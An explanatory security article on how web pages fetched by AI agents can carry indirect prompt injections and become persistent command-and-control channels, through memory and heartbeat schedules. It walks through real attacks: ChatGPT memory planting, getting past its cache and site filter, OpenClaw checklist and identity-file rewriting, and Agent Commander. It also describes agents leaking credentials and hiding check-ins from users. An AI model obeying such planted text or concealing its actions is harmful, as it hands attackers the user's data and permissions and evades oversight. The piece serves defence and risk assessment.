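# Fetched Web Pages as Remote Control Channels for AI Agents

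## How an AI agent reads a web page and why it may obey it

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Ordinary software around the model carries out the actions, such as editing a file, sending a message or opening a web page. The model receives both its instructions and the web pages it opens as text, so instructions written into a page can end up directing the agent. They can be written by the page owner, which here means anyone who can change the text the agent receives from the page, including an intruder or someone who leaves a comment. If the agent also keeps notes between sessions or returns to the page on a schedule, the page owner may be able to keep directing it, much as the operator of malicious software sends new orders to an infected computer.

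### One request, step by step

Suppose a user gives an agent the address of an article and asks for a summary. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. The software assembles a prompt from the developer's general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that the software carries out. Here the model calls the fetch tool with the article's address. The software retrieves the page, appends its text to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model replies to the user instead of making another tool call.

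Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for a fetch tool that runs on the company's servers, includes a sample of the same exchange. The sample contains a sentence announcing the fetch, the call with the page's address, the full text of the page, and then the analysis. An average page is about 2,500 tokens (the word fragments in which models read) and a long documentation page is about 25,000, while the user's request was perhaps a dozen words. At the second step, then, the model is reading far more text from the page owner than from the user.

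All of this text sits in the context window, which is everything the model takes into account at one step. Each new prompt in Codex contains the previous one in full, and the history carries over when the user sends another message. So the page stays in the context window after the model has summarised it, until the session ends or the software compresses the history. The model also doesn't have to follow a fetch with a summary. If the agent has a tool for sending email, the model's next output can be a call to that tool instead.

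### How web text gets in

An agent can receive web text without having a fetch tool, so the list of its tools does not settle what it reads.

Fetch tools differ in what they pass to the model. Anthropic's provider-run tool does not run a page's JavaScript, and it sometimes returns a stored copy, which may be older than the live page. Other products put a second model between the page and the main model. For most pages in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the main model sends a question, and a separate model call reads the page and returns an answer. This keeps most of the page owner's words from the main model, but the second model still reads all of them, and its answer depends on them.

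An agent with shell access (permission to run operating-system commands) can download pages onto the user's machine with a standard program such as curl. In its instructions for turning off Claude Code's fetch tool, Anthropic warns administrators that an agent allowed to run commands can still reach any address if it is outside a sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a process can reach). Pages downloaded this way are raw source code unless something strips out the markup first.

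Other agents drive a full browser. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of how websites can recognise agents, distinguishes three types: those that look at screenshots, those that read the page's underlying structure, and those that read its accessibility tree, the outline of labels and controls that browsers prepare for screen readers. The tree is appealing because it can be much shorter than the page's HTML. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single form field, "Total Weight (kg)", took more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of accessibility tree.

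Search results bring in less text than fetched pages do. Claude Code's search tool returns only titles and addresses, though the page owner still writes the titles. Some other systems include extracts from the pages.

Automatic link previews are the route that users are least likely to notice. Many assistants fetch the title and description of any address that comes up in a conversation. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silent Egress* that this text enters the context window although the user neither asked for it nor sees it. This happens whichever model the assistant uses, but their experiments tested only one small open model on unfiltered page text, so they are weak evidence of how often a commercial assistant would act on a preview.

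### Text that a person cannot see

A browser applies a page's style rules before displaying it. Most fetch tools pass the page to a text extractor, which generally ignores those rules. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested the consequences on a multi-agent system he runs at home. In September 2026 he briefly published a fake council page about bin collections, containing six instructions for any AI that read it. One was a visible note addressed to AI assistants. The other five were hidden from human readers: in a comment in the page's source code, in an image's text description, in a block that the style rules switched off, in white text on a white background, and in a one-pixel element.

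The extractor dropped the comment and the image description because neither counts as body text. The other four instructions, three of which were invisible to a person, reached the model looking exactly like the collection days.

The six instructions told the agent reading them to write a file, run a command, create a task, email Saxton's configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and tell him that the £52 subscription was free. He asked about the bins from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run shell commands, write files, create tasks and send email. Each time, the system gave the right price and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. Saxton checked afterwards and found no new file, task, message or agent.

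This result comes from one page, with one set of wordings, on one person's system. Saxton does not rely on it himself, because "a refusal the model chooses is a behaviour, not a control". He relies on a program outside the model that blocks an agent from running commands, writing or sending anything once it has read a page.

The hidden text that reaches an agent depends on how the agent receives the page. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) collected more than 15,000 instructions to AI systems from live websites and found about 70% of them in places that browsers never display, such as source comments, metadata and the headers that a server sends ahead of a page. An extractor like Saxton's would discard most of these, but a link preview would keep some because it is built from metadata.

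A user who opens the same address in a browser may not see what the agent received, even in the source code. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from 10,000 popular sites twice, once as an ordinary browser and once under the name ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's page fetcher uses. The requests under the agent's name got the same page on 74% of sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. Text written only for agents was rare, but a site can easily serve it, and a user who sees only the agent's answer has no way to notice.

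### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In the direct form, a user types text meant to override the developer's instructions to a model. In the indirect form, someone with no access to the system places instructions in material that an agent reads while working for somebody else, and the agent follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model approves it.

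The indirect form got its name in February 2023 from Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues showed that it could be the author of anything the model retrieved. One of their targets was Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant, which could read whatever page was open in the Edge browser. They put instructions in the page's source comments, where no user would see them, and the assistant followed them. (Saxton's extractor discarded exactly this kind of text three and a half years later.)

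### Why the model has no reliable boundary

In SQL injection, an older and similar attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database engine never runs the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent way to separate the two. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, including any command in a web page.

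Developers label the parts of a prompt. Codex ranks system and developer messages above user messages, and many products mark tool results as a separate class. Training teaches models to give the lower classes less authority. But a label records which channel text came through, not who wrote it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, notes that applications often paste outside content into the user's message, in which case that content is wrongly labeled as the user's.

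The labels also affect models less than their designers intended. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect which label a passage carried. They used the same training passages under every label, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then labelled text that sounded like a user as a tool result. In three models, the probes gave this text a 79% to 88% chance of being the user's and less than a 20% chance of being a tool's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This correlation does not prove that the confusion caused the leaks, but the probes measured it before the model produced any output, so it is hard to explain as a result of that output.

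David C's claim that models make no distinction at all is nevertheless too strong. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models the same command, sometimes as a request to carry out and sometimes as a note to summarise. The models did represent the difference, because a probe could tell the cases apart with a score of about 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the formatting cues pointed the wrong way. The researchers then altered this internal signal in one of the models while it was choosing between two tools. Changes in the earlier layers they tested never affected the choice, while changes in later layers flipped 82% to 98% of choices. A probe could therefore read the distinction in layers where it had no effect on what the model did next. Larger models may behave differently, but nobody has shown one in which the signal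 is reliable, so anyone deciding what an agent may do has to plan for it to fail sometimes.

### The confused deputy

An agent that obeys instructions on a fetched page is what computer security has long called a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that an outsider misdirects. The page owner cannot send mail from the user's account, but may get the agent to send it by writing instructions on the page. Lan and colleagues note a difference from the classic case, in which the program loses track of whom it is serving. The agent is serving the right person but is unsure what that person wanted, because the user did ask it to read the page.

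Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. By that standard, whoever wrote Saxton's bin page had access to a shell and a mailbox when his research agent read it, although nothing happened. If the model reading the page had had no tools, the worst outcome would have been a wrong price.

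### Fresh instructions from an attacker's server

Greshake and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could keep giving new instructions to a model that an earlier injection had taken over. They built a small chat application on GPT-4 with tools for searching, fetching URLs, handling email and storing notes. In their "remote control" test, when the user asks something, the compromised model first fetches new instructions from the attacker's server and then answers as they direct. The instruction in the test was to talk like a pirate, and the model did.

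It was a demonstration in miniature. The server was a mock-up, every tool returned content prepared in advance, and the application made no real web requests. The paper suggests that regular repetition could give an attacker a lasting back door, but the test covered a single round. (A companion test had the model save planted text to its notes and fall under its influence again after a reset.)

Developers now train models to resist planted commands, and plain ones usually failed against the recent models that Ye and colleagues tested. Anthropic's fetch tool rejects addresses that the model made up but accepts those that appeared in a page it fetched earlier. Agents also have more tools now. The 2023 application relied on a simulated web connection and a simulated memory, while Saxton's home system has real web access, a shell, email and scheduled jobs.

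## How one page can steer an agent's later tasks

Greshake and colleagues separately tested instructions fetched from the web and notes planted in an agent's memory. A researcher has since combined the two in a commercial product, and in January 2026 a popular website also combined them, openly and with its users' agreement.

### One bad task or a standing channel

If the research agent had obeyed the instruction on Saxton's bin page, it would have emailed his configuration files to a stranger, a serious leak. But the page's author would have had to choose that instruction before the agent arrived, and the page would have stopped influencing the agent when the session ended.

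An outsider who controls a page the agent keeps fetching can see the results of one instruction before writing the next, so they don't have to plan them all in advance. The page can also be harmless when someone checks it and contain malicious instructions a week later.

Security specialists call such a channel command and control, or C2. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), C2 requires that the planted instructions persist and that the application keep fetching text from the internet that the outsider can change.

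Neither condition is enough by itself. In September 2024, a researcher's web page planted a memory in ChatGPT that made it leak data from later conversations. The instruction persisted, but it did the same thing every time because no new instructions arrived. If an agent fetches pages but keeps nothing, the outsider has to wait for a user to send it back to the page.

Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. In the retrieval-dependent kind, the instructions sit in an email, a document or a calendar invitation, and they reach the model only when the application looks that item up, which may not happen for months. In the retrieval-independent kind, they sit in the application's long-term memory, which it loads into every conversation whatever the subject, so they are present from the first message of the next chat.

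If a user tells an agent to check a supplier's price page every morning, the agent will fetch that page daily without anyone asking a related question. Each visit gives the page's owner another chance to steer the agent, but the owner still has to get the model to treat the page's text as instructions. If the scheduled task tells the agent to follow whatever the page says, the owner no longer has to do this.

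### The seven stages, and how few attacks reached the fifth

In network security, a "kill chain" is the sequence of stages in an intrusion. Brodt and colleagues apply the term to prompts that behave like malware, which they call promptware. Their chain starts with initial access, when hostile text enters the context window. The next stage is privilege escalation, in which the text gets the model to disregard its training or its developer's rules. In reconnaissance, the model searches on the attacker's behalf for files, tools and places to store things. The next stages are persistence, command and control, and lateral movement, which is the spread to other agents, users or programs. The last stage is the action the attacker wanted, such as stealing data or moving money.

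Attackers can skip or merge stages. Command and control (C2) depends on persistence, but no later stage requires C2, so an attacker who wants to steal a single file doesn't need a standing channel.

The paper applies this scheme to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Counting its incident table row by row gives these totals:

| Period | Incidents | Four or more stages | Persistence | C2 through prompts |
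|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 12 | 1 |
| Total | 36 | 22 | 17 | 2 |

(The abstract puts the number with four or more stages at 21 or above, and the introduction at 15 or above. The paper's own summary table agrees with the row count of 22. Fifteen is the figure for the last period alone.)

Of the 17 attacks that left something behind, only two used it as a channel for new instructions. One targeted ChatGPT in October 2024. The other, Reprompt, targeted Microsoft Copilot in January 2026 and made it repeatedly fetch new prompts from an attacker's server. Reprompt lasted only as long as the session, so only the ChatGPT attack counts if persistence means lasting beyond the session.

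This number is small, but it does not measure how hard C2 is. Most of the entries are researchers' demonstrations, and researchers often stop once they have shown that data can leak. The list also ends just before a series of demonstrations against a new kind of assistant that starts itself on a schedule.

In some other incidents on the list, the attacker did establish C2, but through conventional malware. The injected text got the agent to run code that installed the malware, which then received commands in the usual way, without the language model. Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) describes a different case, in which malware already on a computer relays its messages through an assistant's web browsing. The assistant carries the attacker's commands but is not controlled by them.

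### ChatGPT's memory, October 2024

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who blogs as Embrace The Red, developed the ChatGPT attack. By then, ChatGPT could save notes about a user and load them into later conversations. In his demonstration in *AI Domination*, a user opens a discussion thread on GitHub, the code-hosting site, through ChatGPT. Text in the thread leads ChatGPT to save a note telling itself to go back to GitHub for further instructions and carry them out.

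The user had to open the thread only once. After that, Rehberger could change what ChatGPT did by posting orders on GitHub. He planned for ChatGPT to check for orders once a day, but for the demonstration he had it check whenever a new conversation began or the user said hello. One order changed the name ChatGPT had stored for the user. Another made it generate a picture based on the user's stored memories, which showed that the orders could trigger its tools as well as alter its replies.

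Two ChatGPT features stood in the way. ChatGPT cached pages, so a second visit to the same address would have returned the old instruction. It also filtered which sites it would open. Rehberger got around both. The filter trusted GitHub, where anyone with an account can post, so he didn't need his own server. He then found another trusted service through which ChatGPT could send him the user's data.

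He reported this to OpenAI in early October 2024, so his findings don't show how ChatGPT behaves now. They still matter to anyone assessing a fetch tool, because the channel worked with only browsing and a memory that the model could write to. ChatGPT had no shell on the user's computer and no access to the files there.

### Moltbook, where nobody had to attack

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant by Peter Steinberger, made scheduled waking common. It runs continuously on the user's computer, takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can read files and run commands. It passed 100,000 stars on GitHub within about two months of its release.

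OpenClaw has a heartbeat, a scheduled step in which the agent works through a checklist without being asked. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the software prompts the model every 30 minutes by default to read the checklist file and raise anything that needs attention. If the model replies with an agreed code for "nothing to report", the software drops the reply and the user sees nothing. This spares the user up to 48 unnecessary messages a day, but it also means a task on the checklist can run all day without appearing in the chat.

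Moltbook, a social network on which agents post and comment, appeared in late January 2026 and relied on this mechanism. To join, a user sent their agent a link to a sign-up file and told it to follow the instructions. Willison (2026) went through the file on 30 January in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. The file's instructions were to save several of Moltbook's files to the user's computer, register an account and add an entry to the agent's own heartbeat checklist. The entry was an instruction to fetch a particular file from Moltbook's site and follow it if at least four hours had passed since the last visit.

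The files the agent saved at sign-up included a copy of the same heartbeat file, but the checklist pointed to the live version, which Moltbook could rewrite at any time. If the checklist had pointed to the saved copy, a careful user could have read it once and known what the agent would do.

This meets both of Brodt and colleagues' conditions, because the entry persisted in the checklist and the agent kept fetching text that somebody else could change. Yet nobody had hidden text or tricked a model. Users had told their agents to follow a public file, whether or not they read it first, and in that sense had agreed to the arrangement. Training a model to resist planted commands would have given it no basis for refusing, since the instruction came from its own user.

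Whoever held the domain therefore had control. Willison remarked that users had to hope the owner never turned against them and nobody broke into the site. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* compares the result to an "opt-in botnet". A botnet is a group of hijacked computers controlled by one operator, but here people had enrolled their own machines. The site could also change owners without any change to the agents' checklists. Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Meta said on 10 March 2026 it had agreed to buy the site. Such a purchase gives the new owner some control over every agent whose checklist still includes the entry.

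### Did editing the file change what agents did?

Moltbook's operators edited their instruction files several times in the first weeks, and *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) used the edits as a natural experiment. The University of Passau group recovered 41 archived snapshots of three files and found six changes. They then compared activity on the site before and after each change, using a dataset of 1.3 million posts.

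Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the heartbeat file and, among other changes, told agents not to post just because time had passed. Posts fell by 48%, from 33,868 a day to 17,616. In an earlier edit, on 5 February, Moltbook had shortened the check-in interval from four hours to 30 minutes, so the file controlled both how often agents returned and what they did on each visit.

Some of the other results are weaker than they look. New agents' average first-day activity fell from about 33 actions to 4 after Moltbook introduced limits for them, but its server may have enforced those limits regardless of what the agents had read. Posts promoting cryptocurrency on the main board fell 83% after a new rule against them, but posting of all kinds was falling at the time, and crypto's share of the board fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%.

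Even the March result rests on four days of data with no comparison group. Also, not every account was run by an agent. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million registered accounts, and that anyone could post as an agent with a simple script, which would not read the heartbeat file. The 48% is therefore a poor estimate of how closely agents obey, but it is consistent with the edit's instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that agents largely ignored general advice in the reference files, such as to upvote good posts. When the March rewrite made upvoting an explicit instruction in the heartbeat file, the share of comments with an upvote rose, though only from 4.4% to 4.8%. If this pattern holds elsewhere, defenders have more reason to scrutinize the heartbeat checklist than the documents around it.

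### What the January 2026 security failure exposed

People other than Moltbook's owner could also reach the agents. On 31 January, the day after Willison's post, Wiz told Moltbook that its database was open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that a key in the site's public code gave full access to the data because nobody had switched on the rules that should have restricted access. Wiz could read access tokens for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained passwords to other services. The tokens would have let an outsider post as any agent on the site, but they did not give access to the computers those agents ran on.

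Wiz could also write to the database, which it proved by changing a live post. It could still do this after Moltbook's first fixes had closed off the most sensitive tables. Moltbook blocked write access at 00:44 UTC on 1 February and finished its repairs by 01:00, about three hours after Wiz first made contact.

Wiz does not report that the heartbeat file was exposed, and there is no evidence that an intruder could have rewritten it. An intruder could have rewritten the posts that thousands of agents were reading, but agents treat a post as something to read and perhaps answer, so the attack would still have required a successful indirect prompt injection. Changing the heartbeat file would not have required one, because the agents already had orders to follow it.

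Posts were a risk even when the database was closed, because anyone could write one. For *When Agents Talk* (2026), the security firm 10a Labs classified 228,684 Moltbook posts from the site's first weeks and labelled 18.28% of them harmful. Most of those were labelled "manipulative", a category the firm admits may be too broad. A more reliable figure is the 1.48%, or 3,378 posts, that the firm classed as explicitly malicious and had a specialist review. These included attempts to collect passwords and to get agents to run commands, route their traffic through outside servers or install untrusted add-ons. They often appeared in ordinary discussions about how agents work, which an agent looking for practical tips would read.

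Irregular describes how such a post could keep affecting an agent after the agent reads it, but does not report seeing this happen. An agent that can edit its own checklist might copy a malicious line into it, and at the next heartbeat the line would look like something the user wanted. Checklist items are also short, which leaves little room to note where the line came from. Other companies had meanwhile tested how an outsider could plant an entry in OpenClaw.

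### Planting the entry from outside

*Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company HiddenLayer, describes an attack that began when a user asked OpenClaw to summarise a web page. Instructions in the page got the agent to run a command that added lines to the heartbeat checklist. Every 30 minutes after that, the agent checked HiddenLayer's server for new tasks and did them. In one of these tasks, it sent off the user's access keys, which OpenClaw stored as plain text.

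The first step in this attack already used the shell, and the researchers point out that they could have done anything they liked then. The heartbeat entry made their access last and let them decide later how to use it.

They blame the design more than the model. OpenClaw let the model decide which files to change and which commands to run, with no approval step and no sandbox unless the user turned one on. It also built the model's standing instructions from files the agent could edit. Operating systems have long had a rule that a program should not be able to rewrite the instructions it is running. OpenClaw broke this rule by default, so a single successful injection could become part of the agent's instructions in every later session.

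Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* achieved the same result by a different method. OpenClaw read a document during routine office work, and text deep in the document led it to connect a new chat account belonging to the attacker. The agent then took orders from that account as it would from its user. Zenity used the account to have the agent schedule a task on the computer that rewrote the agent's identity file every two minutes. OpenClaw loads this file into every interaction, and the rewritten version included a command to collect further instructions from an outside address.

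The second channel no longer depended on the first, so a user who noticed the strange chat account and removed it would have felt safe while the agent kept fetching orders. Deleting the bad lines from the identity file would not have helped for long either, because the scheduled task would have put them back within two minutes. Zenity exploited no software flaw, so there was no single bug to patch.

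MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, mapped the known attack routes against OpenClaw and listed changing an agent's settings among the most frequent techniques, alongside prompt injection and tool misuse.

The HiddenLayer and Zenity demonstrations show only that such a takeover can work. Neither company gives a success rate, and both sell security products for AI systems. *OpenClaw or Open Door?* (Underhill, 2026) reported on 4 February that there was no sign of anyone using Zenity's method outside the laboratory.

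### Agent Commander, March 2026

Rehberger returned to the subject 17 months after the ChatGPT report with Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander*, which presents a server built to manage many hijacked agents at once. The agents check in regularly, and the operator types a task in plain language. Each agent then works out how to do the task with whatever tools it has, whereas the operator of an ordinary botnet has to send exact commands and know about the machine receiving them. In one example, Rehberger asked an agent to open its user's email inbox, take a screenshot and upload it.

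He enrolled OpenClaw through an email that no person had to open, Kimi Claw through a document that the user asked it to analyse, and NanoClaw through a website it visited. He used OpenClaw's heartbeat for persistence. NanoClaw has no heartbeat, so the injected text added a scheduled task instead.

The heartbeat suited him because it runs often, usually in the agent's main session, and the "nothing to report" code hid the check-ins from the user. Hiding them this way worked "surprisingly well". Users also often assign heartbeats to a cheaper model to save money, so the most exposed routine runs on the model least likely to notice anything wrong. NanoClaw had a similar weakness by accident, because its default setup named no model and the software fell back on one so old that the attack was easy. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time, caught more of his attempts, but after some testing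 he found reliable ways past it.

His control was far from complete. Some compromised agents carried out only part of their heartbeat instructions, and one stopped following them altogether after a while. Another missed the planted entry when it arrived and when it ran, but noticed it later while condensing the day's notes into a memory file. Rehberger does not say how many agents he ran or how often each of these things happened, so we can't calculate rates from his account. He has not released the tool and has no immediate plans to.

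An agent's unreliability is less of a problem for an attacker when the agent checks in repeatedly. Suppose an agent carries out a given order at only 5% of its check-ins, independently each time. If it checks in every 30 minutes, the chance that it obeys at least once in a day is 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or about 91%. Real check-ins are not independent, because the same model reads much the same text each time, and the chance would fall to zero if the agent stopped obeying. The attacker also gets far fewer tries at planting the entry, and Rehberger found that partial obedience was a particular problem at that stage.

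## Judging page-fetching against shell access

HiddenLayer could run commands on a user's computer through a web page because OpenClaw had shell access. Rehberger's 2024 attack on ChatGPT, which had no shell access, reached only conversations and stored memories. Anyone deciding what web access to give an agent therefore has to consider its other permissions too.

The case for treating a fetch tool as seriously as a shell goes like this:

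1. Text from a fetched page enters the context window from which the model chooses its next tool call.
2. The page owner can change that text at any time.
3. If the agent obeys the text, the page owner can use every permission the agent holds.

### How far each step holds

In the usual agent loop, the model reads a page just before it decides what to do next, and it often acts through accounts the user has logged in to. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare a complete hijack to letting a stranger write the input for a function that runs any code it receives. They distinguish this from attacks that keep the task and change only its result. For example, a seller might plant instructions that get an agent to buy an imitation watch instead of the well-known brand the user wanted.

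Some agents put a barrier between the page and the model that picks the actions. In Claude Code, for example, a separate model reads most pages. Piet and colleagues want agents to go further and write a complete program for the task before they see any page. So Step 1 is true of the most common design, but developers can choose a different one.

The page owner's control over what the agent reads also has limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default searches an index that OpenAI maintains and does not open live pages. An edit reaches the agent only after OpenAI has indexed it, so the page is a slow channel for new instructions. Instructions already in the index can still reach the agent, and OpenAI tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

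Piet and colleagues assume that a site's operator would not attack visiting agents, because attacking its own users would damage its reputation, and they count only third parties such as reviewers, advertisers and sellers as attackers. That assumption is reasonable for a large shop, but much less so for a site set up last week or a domain that has just changed hands. An agent working through search results may open all three kinds of site in one task.

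Step 3 matters most. A hijacked agent can't send email if it has no way to do so, and any approval prompt or sandbox still applies. Within those limits, though, the page owner's actions look legitimate because the agent performs them with the user's credentials. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns security teams that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions anyone authorised.

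These qualifications leave a narrower claim than "fetching is as dangerous as a shell". The harm to expect from hostile pages is roughly a product:

chance of meeting hostile text × chance of obeying it × damage the agent's permissions allow

A fetch tool raises the chance that an agent will encounter hostile text, while a shell raises the damage that text can cause. Page owners pose little risk to an agent that has a shell but reads only its owner's files, or to one that reads the whole web but can only answer questions. When an agent has both tools, the chance of exposure and the potential damage are both high, and only the model's resistance to hostile instructions limits the risk.

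### What a page owner gains from four agents

Every row of the table assumes the worst case, in which the agent obeys the page, can fetch any public address, and runs without a sandbox or anyone approving its actions.

| Agent | Read | Change | Send | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching only | The user's question and anything else in the context window | The answer | Web requests, which can carry text from the context window | Nothing |
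| Fetching and private data | Also the emails, files or records the agent can open | The answer | Those emails, files or records, inside web requests | Nothing |
| Fetching, memory and a schedule | The context window, saved notes and later conversations | Saved notes, scheduled tasks and later answers | Notes and later conversations, repeatedly | No programs, but the agent's own tools while the user is away |
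| Fetching and a shell | Every file the user's account can open | Every file the account can alter, including the agent's settings | Any of this, to any destination the network allows | Any program the account can run |

An agent that can only fetch pages puts the least at risk, provided that it is isolated: it should start each task with an empty context window, hold no logins and have no access to a company's internal pages. A hostile page can still give it a false answer that someone may act on. The user's question can also be sensitive. A user who asks about an unannounced merger puts private information in the context window, even if the agent isn't connected to any private data.

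Private data matters more than its row suggests, because the agent can leak it without an email tool. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that any tool that can make a web request can carry stolen information out, whether it calls a service, loads an image or shows a link for the user to click. The address sent to the server can contain the data. Lan and colleagues tested this route in *Silent Egress*. A fetch tool can therefore both bring in the hostile instruction and send out the data.

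A search tool may leak data in the same way. Willison also describes a finding by Abi Raghuram about Notion 3.0, a workspace product whose agent could read a company's documents. Hidden text in a PDF got the agent to put a client list into a web address and pass that address to the search tool. The tool accepted addresses as well as search terms, so it sent the list to an outsider, even though a reviewer would expect it only to find pages.

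If an agent has memory and runs on a schedule, the page owner can keep directing it after the session ends. The agent may hold nothing worth stealing when it reads the page. Its notes fill up later, as the user mentions colleagues, travel plans and account numbers, and an instruction planted earlier can make the agent collect all of it.

A shell provides most of the capabilities in the other rows. Shell commands can open private files, write to the agent's notes and schedule tasks, as HiddenLayer's attack did. GitHub warns users of Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, that a shell command can do anything their own account can do. A shell can also bypass limits on the agent's other tools. Willison recounts an attack by the security firm PromptArmor on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The model first tried to open a file of access keys with the ordinary file tools, which refused because the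 project had marked the file as excluded. It then read the file with a shell command.

### Where fetching and a shell differ

Page-fetching and shell access differ most clearly in the case at the top of the table. If an isolated agent can only output an answer, a page owner can at worst mislead one reader and learn what they asked, whereas a stranger with a shell could run commands on the machine.

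A page also gives an attacker less reliable control than a shell. A computer runs the commands typed into a shell, but a model may ignore instructions on a page, and even the compromised agents in Rehberger's 2026 tests skipped parts of their instructions. This makes a page a worse tool than a shell for anyone who needs a precise result at a precise time. The unreliability protects the user less than the average failure rate would suggest, because attackers choose their wording and can keep trying until something works. For this reason, Willison says that "99% is a failing grade" in application security.

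A shell is also dangerous when nobody is attacking. An agent can delete the wrong files or clear a production database by mistake, which Willison treats as a separate problem from prompt injection. A fetch tool alone can't cause either accident. Malicious software is another risk of shell access. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container (a sealed-off software environment) without its own sandbox, a malicious project can send out anything stored in the container, including Codex's credentials.

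If an administrator removes the fetch tool but leaves a networked shell, the agent can still read hostile pages. If the shell is removed and only the fetch tool remains, the page owner loses most of what the table's bottom row lists.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick way to check a combination of permissions for one kind of harm, data theft. An agent has the trifecta if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. In June 2025, Willison listed 17 cases in which such attacks had worked against real products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Users who combine tools from different suppliers have no vendor to make such fixes for them.

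The check applies to the whole agent because a reviewer who approves tools one at a time can miss the trifecta when each tool supplies only part of it. Sometimes a single tool supplies all three parts. GitHub's official connector for AI agents, for example, could read public issue reports, which anyone can file, open private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

The fetching-only agent has two of the three parts of the trifecta, since it reads untrusted pages and its requests reach outside servers. It lacks the third, private data, as long as users keep private matters out of their questions. Connecting a mailbox adds that third part, and the person who connects it may not notice because they have added only permission to read. The agent with memory can acquire private data as its notes accumulate, without anyone changing a setting. The agent with a shell normally has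 all three parts from the start, unless it runs on a machine with no private files or no network.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft. A page can get an agent to delete a folder, buy the wrong product or save a false memory without making it send any data out. The trifecta also doesn't distinguish between an agent that could leak one mailbox once and an agent that could leak every conversation for a year. For the agent with memory and a schedule, how long it is exposed may matter more than what is in its notes today.

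### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on an older rule for browser programmers. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* allows code to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version allows an agent at most two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
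- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three in one session should not run on its own. Meta calls for a person to approve its actions or for another reliable check. The limit is meant to last until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

Meta describes several hypothetical agents. A travel assistant has A and B because it searches the web and has access to the user's private details. To restrict C, a person confirms every booking, and the assistant may not open web addresses it has constructed itself. A research assistant has A and C because it sends requests to arbitrary addresses and reads the responses. To restrict B, it runs in a sandboxed browser without the user's logins. A coding agent has B and C because it changes production systems. To restrict A, Meta would filter what the agent reads according to who wrote it.

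In the research assistant example, Meta counts requests to arbitrary addresses as external communication (C), so an agent that only fetches pages has A and C and may run unsupervised. If it can also access private data (B), it has all three properties and needs supervision. A reviewer who treats fetching only as input (A) would count just A and B, and would mistakenly let the agent with private data run unsupervised.

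The developer of the private-data agent can get back under the limit in two ways. One is to restrict the addresses the agent may open, as with the travel assistant. The other is a one-way switch, where the agent does its web research first and loses outside communication before it opens any private file. The hostile text may still be in the context window after the switch, but the agent should have no way to send anything. The software would also have to remove live links and images from the answer, because Willison counts those as ways to get data out.

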